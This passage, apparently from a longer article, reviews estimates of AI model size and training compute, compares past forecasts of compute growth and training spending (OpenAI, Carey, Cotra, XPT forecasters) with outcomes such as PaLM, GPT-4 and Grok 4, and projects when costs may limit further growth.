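Benjamin and Lawrence take the gap between the two answers as a sign that the method is too sensitive, though they still think the idea behind it is sound. They don't claim that 1.5 trillion is GPT-5.5's true size. Li has apparently since revised the paper, which now drops 89 of the questions because of shared names and unclear labels, and gives ranges instead of single figures for closed models. It also treats the results for some heavily safety-trained models as lower bounds, because these models may refuse questions they could answer.

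Prices and speeds provide an independent check on parameter estimates, but not much reassurance. For GPT-4o, Li originally estimated 720 billion parameters and Erdil about 200 billion. The two methods share almost no assumptions, and their estimates differ by a factor of 3.6, more than either author's stated margin of error.

Epoch AI grades the figures in its model database by uncertainty. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a "confident" figure should be within a factor of 3 of the truth nine times out of ten, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. A speculative size of 1 trillion parameters could belong to a model with anywhere from 32 billion to 31 trillion.

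## Training compute: the measured trend, the forecasts and the outcome

As far as outsiders can tell, the largest useful language models have not grown much since GPT-4, but the compute used to train them has kept rising. GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 1,600 times as much. That is a doubling every 5.8 months, slower than the rate OpenAI measured in 2018 but much faster than most forecasters expected in 2022.

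### Why OpenAI got 3.4 months and others got 10

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained to play Go in 2017. Doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law for computer chips, would have given a sevenfold rise over the same period. OpenAI based the trend on 15 well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time and for which enough detail had been published to make an estimate.

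Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, repeated the measurement with more than 100 systems and split the recent ones into two groups. Among most systems since 2010, training compute doubled every 5.7 months. Starting with an earlier version of AlphaGo in late 2015, a few large companies trained systems with 10 to 100 times as much compute as the rest. Among these larger systems, compute doubled every 9.9 months.

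| Measurement | Systems | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 | 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 months |
| Lyzhov, 2021 | OpenAI's and 7 newer ones | 2018 to 2020 | more than 2 years |
| Sevilla and colleagues, ordinary systems | 72 | 2010 to 2022 | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, very large systems | 16 | September 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 months |

OpenAI's trend line starts among the ordinary systems and ends among the very large ones, so its slope includes the jump between the two groups. By a rough calculation, compute that doubles every 3.4 months rises 300,000-fold in 62 months, while compute that doubles every 5.7 months rises about 1,900-fold. The two increases differ by a factor of about 160, close to the two orders of magnitude that separate the groups. Extending OpenAI's line past 2018 therefore meant assuming a second jump of the same kind.

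In *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), Alex Lyzhov reported that compute for the largest training run had less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the previous three years. GPT-3 needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

Part of that stall came from a shift in the largest training runs from games to text. According to *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), the first two systems above 10²³ FLOP were versions of AlphaGo, and language models didn't reach that scale until 2020. Language models were growing fast in the meantime. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute as Turing-NLG had three months earlier.

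The 9.9-month figure is also weakly supported. It is based on 16 systems, and its uncertainty range is 7.7 to 17.1 months. Sevilla and colleagues chose the members of the very large group by intuition and only afterwards found a statistical rule that matched their choice. They acknowledge that the apparent slowdown may be noise. Among systems that set a new record for compute, they found that growth was as fast after September 2015 as before.

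### From GPT-3 to PaLM

GPT-3 and PaLM were the largest language models at either end of this period for which OpenAI and Google published compute figures. Training PaLM took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³, and PaLM appeared 22 months later. An eightfold increase is three doublings, so compute doubled about every seven and a half months.

| Doubling time | Growth over those 22 months | Implied compute for PaLM, FLOP |
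|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months (OpenAI) | 92-fold | 2.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 5.7 months (ordinary systems) | 15-fold | 4.7 × 10²⁴ |
| about 7.4 months (what happened) | 8-fold | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 9.9 months (very large systems) | 5-fold | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |

If training compute had grown at OpenAI's rate, PaLM would have used more than Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which came out a year later. Both of the newer rates give projections within a factor of two of PaLM's actual compute.

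A trend measured from only two models is unreliable, though. Compute rose another eightfold in the 11 months from PaLM to GPT-4, doubling every 3.7 months. A forecaster who measured only that interval would have concluded that OpenAI's old trend had returned.

### Why the growth had to slow

Ryan Carey made the argument from cost two months after OpenAI's post. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, took OpenAI's figures at face value and asked who could pay for them. The argument has four steps:

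1. Compute for the largest experiments doubles every 3.5 months, or about tenfold a year.
2. The price of compute falls tenfold only every 4 to 12 years.
3. The cost of the largest experiment therefore rises six- to ninefold a year.
4. No company can raise its budget for one experiment at that pace for long.

*On AI and Compute*, a later discussion of the post, reports Carey's conclusion that the trend could continue for roughly two and a half years at most, even for companies the size of Google and Amazon. The trend would then end by around the start of 2021.

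*AI and Compute*, a 2022 report by Lohn and Musser for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also extrapolated OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time and compared the resulting cost with US GDP. It found that the trend would become unsustainable before the end of the decade, even if compute per dollar doubled every two to four years.

A rough calculation reproduces the result. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train, and US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2019. The training cost would have to double 22 times to match that output, which would take a little over six years at 3.4 months per doubling and so happen in 2026. Cheaper computing would delay this only to early 2027 if compute per dollar doubles every four years, or to autumn 2027 if it doubles every two years.

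Lohn and Musser saw other limits besides money. They doubted that chipmakers could supply enough hardware and that engineers could get such large numbers of chips to work together. They thought a slowdown might already have begun.

Thompson and colleagues argued in 2020 that computing needs were growing faster than hardware was improving, making further progress in deep learning less and less feasible. Their argument depends on diminishing returns, where each further gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute by more than hardware improvements provide at the same cost.

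Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, estimated the diminishing returns to spending more on training. He took OpenAI's published curve for how well GPT models solve programming problems and assumed that GPT-4 had cost $100 million. On that curve, a $10 million model writes a working program about 64% of the time, a $100 million model about 74%, a $1 billion model about 80%, and a $1 trillion model only just over 91%. Lohn also noted that a system built around GPT-4 had already reached 94.4% on the same test, which is higher than the estimate for a trillion-dollar model.

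Carey's second and fourth steps have held up. Epoch AI found that compute per dollar for the best chips improved by about 26% a year, or tenfold every ten years, which is within his range. His first step was already wrong when he wrote it, because the record AlphaGo Zero set in 2017 stood until 2020. He was right that the 3.5-month trend could not last, but his argument rules out only tenfold growth a year. It leaves open whether compute would then grow fivefold a year, twofold or not at all, and much of the later disagreement was about this.

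### Budgets, chips and algorithms

In 2018 OpenAI accepted that cost and physics would end the trend eventually, but thought it could continue for several more years. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, made the most detailed case for rising budgets. In 2020 she published a model of when the compute needed for AI that transforms the economy would become affordable. Its inputs include the price of compute, the most anyone would spend on one training run, and how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed.

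Cotra began her argument on spending with what companies could afford. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion. She thought excitement about deep learning already justified runs costing a few hundred million dollars. If a company believed it could build a transformative model, she expected it to spend about $100 billion on compute by 2040. She capped spending on a single run at 1% of the largest country's annual output. For comparison, the Manhattan Project cost the United States about 1.7% of one year's output in total over five years, and Apollo cost about 3.6% over its four peak years.

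In 2022 Cotra gave three reasons why her first estimates of compute per dollar had been too pessimistic. NVIDIA's newer A100 chip did two to three times as much work per dollar as the V100 she had used as a reference. Big companies paid two to three times less than the rental price she had assumed. Labs were getting about half of a chip's top speed, up from a third. These factors multiply to between 6 and 13.5, and she raised her forecast of compute per dollar in 2025 by a factor of 9.5.

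Most of that is a one-time gain, because a company can negotiate a bulk discount only once and can't use more than 100% of a chip. Such gains can delay Carey's conclusion by a couple of years, but they don't change the long-run rate at which compute gets cheaper.

Better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given result. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that matching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute after seven years of progress, a halving about every 16 months. A 2022 estimate put the halving time at nine months. This partly answers Thompson's worry, since a lab doesn't depend on chips alone for progress. A lab could use the savings to spend less on compute, or it could spend the same and get a better model. Forecasters in 2022 expected labs to spend less more readily than events justified.

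### Compute after PaLM

Epoch AI lists the systems trained on the most chips at the time of their release. The last column gives the compute per chip.

| Model | Date | Training compute, FLOP | Chips | FLOP per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 10,000 | 3.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 4,480 | 1.9 × 10²⁰ |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 6,144 | 4.1 × 10²⁰ |
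| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 25,000 | 8.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 57,000 | 8.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 80,000 | 4.4 × 10²¹ |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 200,000 | 2.5 × 10²¹ |

From PaLM to Grok 4, compute grew about fivefold a year. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, it grew a little over fourfold a year.

Google trained PaLM with fewer chips than OpenAI had used for GPT-3, so the whole eightfold increase in training compute came from more computation per chip. Chips had become faster, runs could last longer, and software kept the chips busier, though the list doesn't separate these causes. After PaLM, developers also used more chips. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the number of chips rose 20-fold and the computation per chip about 80-fold. Lohn and Musser's concern about hardware supply was reasonable, but adding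 chips contributed less to the growth than increasing the computation per chip.

Other developers followed closely behind the leaders. GPT-3's training compute was close to the record for any kind of system in 2020. Rahman and colleagues counted 21 new models above 10²³ FLOP in 2022 and 42 in 2023, or about one every nine days.

Most of these figures are outside estimates, and a company's newer models no longer necessarily use more training compute than its older ones. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which it had released earlier the same year.

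### What forecasters expected companies to spend

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people answered questions about threats to humanity. Eighty were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 were experts in related subjects. One question was how much money would be spent on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

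Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compared the answers with Cotra's. The median superforecaster expected spending of $35 million by 2024, whereas Cotra had expected $1 billion by 2025. Hadshar calculated from the superforecasters' forecasts for 2024 and 2050 that they expected spending to double every 8.4 years, compared with the 2.5 years Cotra had assumed.

That difference had a large effect on the result of Cotra's model. With her own inputs, the model supported her median date of 2050 for transformative AI. With the superforecasters' inputs and everything else unchanged, the median moved to about 2090, and the forecast for spending growth was the largest reason.

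Cost estimates are less certain than compute estimates, because they depend on what a company paid for its chips and how it spreads that cost over several runs. The outcomes for Gemini and Grok 4 below are rough figures, obtained by scaling Epoch AI's estimate of $50 million for GPT-4 by compute. For Grok 4, this gives $1.2 billion at GPT-4's prices, and about $600 million if compute per dollar doubled in the three years between the two runs.

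| Forecast | For | Amount | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | end of 2020 | $20 million | GPT-3, about $4.6 million |
| Cotra, 2020 | end of 2021 | $80 million | Megatron-Turing NLG, about $13 million at GPT-3's prices |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | end of 2024 | $35 million | GPT-4 had cost about $50 million in 2022 |
| XPT experts, 2022 | end of 2024 | $60 million | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, about $120 million at GPT-4's prices |
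| Cotra, 2020 | 2025 | $1 billion | Grok 4, about $600 million |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | end of 2030 | $100 million | passed by 2023 |

Cotra's forecasts were too high in the early years and within a factor of two for 2025. They might be more accurate still when judged as she defined them, because they covered unreleased training runs, which she thought were two to eight times larger than public ones. Multiplying GPT-3's cost by four, for example, gives about $20 million. In 2022 she lowered her estimate of the chance of a billion-dollar run by 2025.

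The superforecasters' figure for 2024 was out of date almost immediately, because OpenAI trained GPT-4 in the year they gave it. The experts did slightly better. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* reports their median of $60 million for 2024, and forecasts of 6% to 20% annual growth after that. Epoch AI was assuming 34% to 91% at the time.

In a personal follow-up, *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, Hadshar judged Cotra a bit too aggressive and the XPT forecasters much too conservative. She picked $650 million for 2025, which she described as a somewhat arbitrary midpoint between Cotra's conservative figure of $300 million and her main one. Hadshar's figure is very close to the rough estimate for Grok 4.

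### Why the superforecasters were so low

In their written reasons, two of the tournament's teams began from the evidence that had discredited OpenAI's trend. One noted that the trend would have required an experiment costing $0.2 to $1.5 billion in 2021, while GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million. It also cited Carey's analysis and calculated that the trend would bring the cost to $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the total budget of even the largest companies. The other team said that training costs had been stuck around $10 million for years.

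All of this was good evidence against a doubling every 3.4 months, but the teams also treated it as evidence of a plateau, so they multiplied current costs by a modest factor. Sevilla and colleagues had published their slower trends months before the tournament began, and extending those would have given much better forecasts. A doubling every 9.9 months from PaLM onward gives 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2024, and a doubling every 5.7 months gives 1.4 × 10²⁶. The largest run on Epoch AI's list by then was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵.

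Some teams also misread DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which addressed how to divide a given amount of compute between model size and training data, not how much compute labs would use. One forecaster argued that there wasn't enough text for models above 100 billion parameters, and concluded that labs would use smaller models and less compute, with GPT-4 not much larger than Chinchilla. In fact, OpenAI used about 36 times as much compute for GPT-4 as DeepMind had for Chinchilla. If anything, the study's advice made large models more expensive to train. Lohn estimates that training a trillion-parameter model would have cost about $25 million under the older advice and about $650 million under Chinchilla's.

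Other reasons were sensible but turned out wrong. Meta and Google were cutting costs in 2022, and falling chip prices might have offset the desire for larger models. A commenter on Hadshar's follow-up pointed out that the forecasters answered before ChatGPT and before Microsoft's largest investment in OpenAI. Another replied that Microsoft had already put a billion dollars into OpenAI in 2019, about half of it as compute. The highest superforecaster estimate for 2030, at the 95th percentile, was $250 million.

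Forecasters also underestimated progress on the tournament's other AI questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 questions that had come due. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts in the field had given them 24.6%. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a program that extended the current trend.

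### Forecasts of compute itself

Spending forecasts depend on prices, but a few people forecast FLOP directly. One Metaculus question asks for the largest amount of compute anyone will have used to train an AI system by each of several dates. For one date that has passed, the median forecast was 17,000 petaflop/s-days, or 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The result was 321,000 petaflop/s-days, 19 times the median and far above the upper quartile of 37,300. The lower of the forecasts still open has a median of about 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Grok 4 had nearly reached by July 2025.

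Lohn wrote in December 2023 that growth in training compute for the largest models appeared to be slowing. He took the models that had come within a factor of ten of the previous record and found that a line with a bend fitted them far better than a straight one. He also pointed to the lengthening gaps between OpenAI's models, which were about 250 days from GPT-1 to GPT-2, 500 from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and 1,000 from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

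He was right about the 2010s trend. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after GPT-3, it would have reached 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP by July 2025, about 170 times the estimate for Grok 4. But growth didn't slow any further in the next year and a half. Compute doubled every 5.5 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and every 6.1 months from GPT-4 to Grok 4, a difference too small to mean much. GPT-5 came about 880 days after GPT-4, a shorter gap than the one between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

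In April 2024, by contrast, Rahman and colleagues extended the recent trend of fourfold growth a year and expected the top models to pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024. The first model on Epoch AI's list to do so was Grok 3, which used 3.5 times that much compute. It came out on 17 February 2025, seven weeks too late for the forecast, which was otherwise about right.

### The limits come back later

Carey's argument also applies to the slower trend, but later. If compute grows 4.2-fold a year, as it did from GPT-3 to Grok 4, and compute per dollar improves by 26% a year, the cost of the largest run rises about 3.3-fold a year. Starting from $600 million in 2025, the cost would reach roughly $70 billion in 2029 and close to $800 billion in 2031. The 2031 figure exceeds Cotra's cap of 1% of national output.

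So either growth in training compute slows before about 2031, or compute gets cheaper much faster than it has, or one company spends an amount on a training run that only governments have spent on a single project. These dates are not very sensitive to the calculation's starting point. If Grok 4 really cost $300 million, each date moves back by about seven months.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) is an open forecasting question on whether anyone will publish a model trained with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before 1 June 2027, with separate forecasts for American and other developers. Grok 4 was the largest known model when the question opened in September 2025, and 10²⁷ FLOP is twice its training compute. At the pace of growth since GPT-3, the largest run would have passed 10²⁷ FLOP by early 2026 and would be near 7 ×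 10²⁷ by the deadline.

For American developers, the question therefore depends as much on disclosure as on growth in compute. Companies seldom publish training compute for closed models, and there is much less public information about the largest runs after Grok 4. A model counts only if its developer states the figure or an outside body, normally Epoch AI, estimates it. Estimates of any confidence grade qualify, even speculative ones. A developer could pass 10²⁷ FLOP without any public figure to show it, and a rough estimate could settle the question for a model that fell short.

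Developers elsewhere are further from the threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K2, one of the best-documented Chinese models of 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train by the compute rule, about 1/300 of the threshold. Even if that figure grew fivefold a year, it would reach only about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2027.
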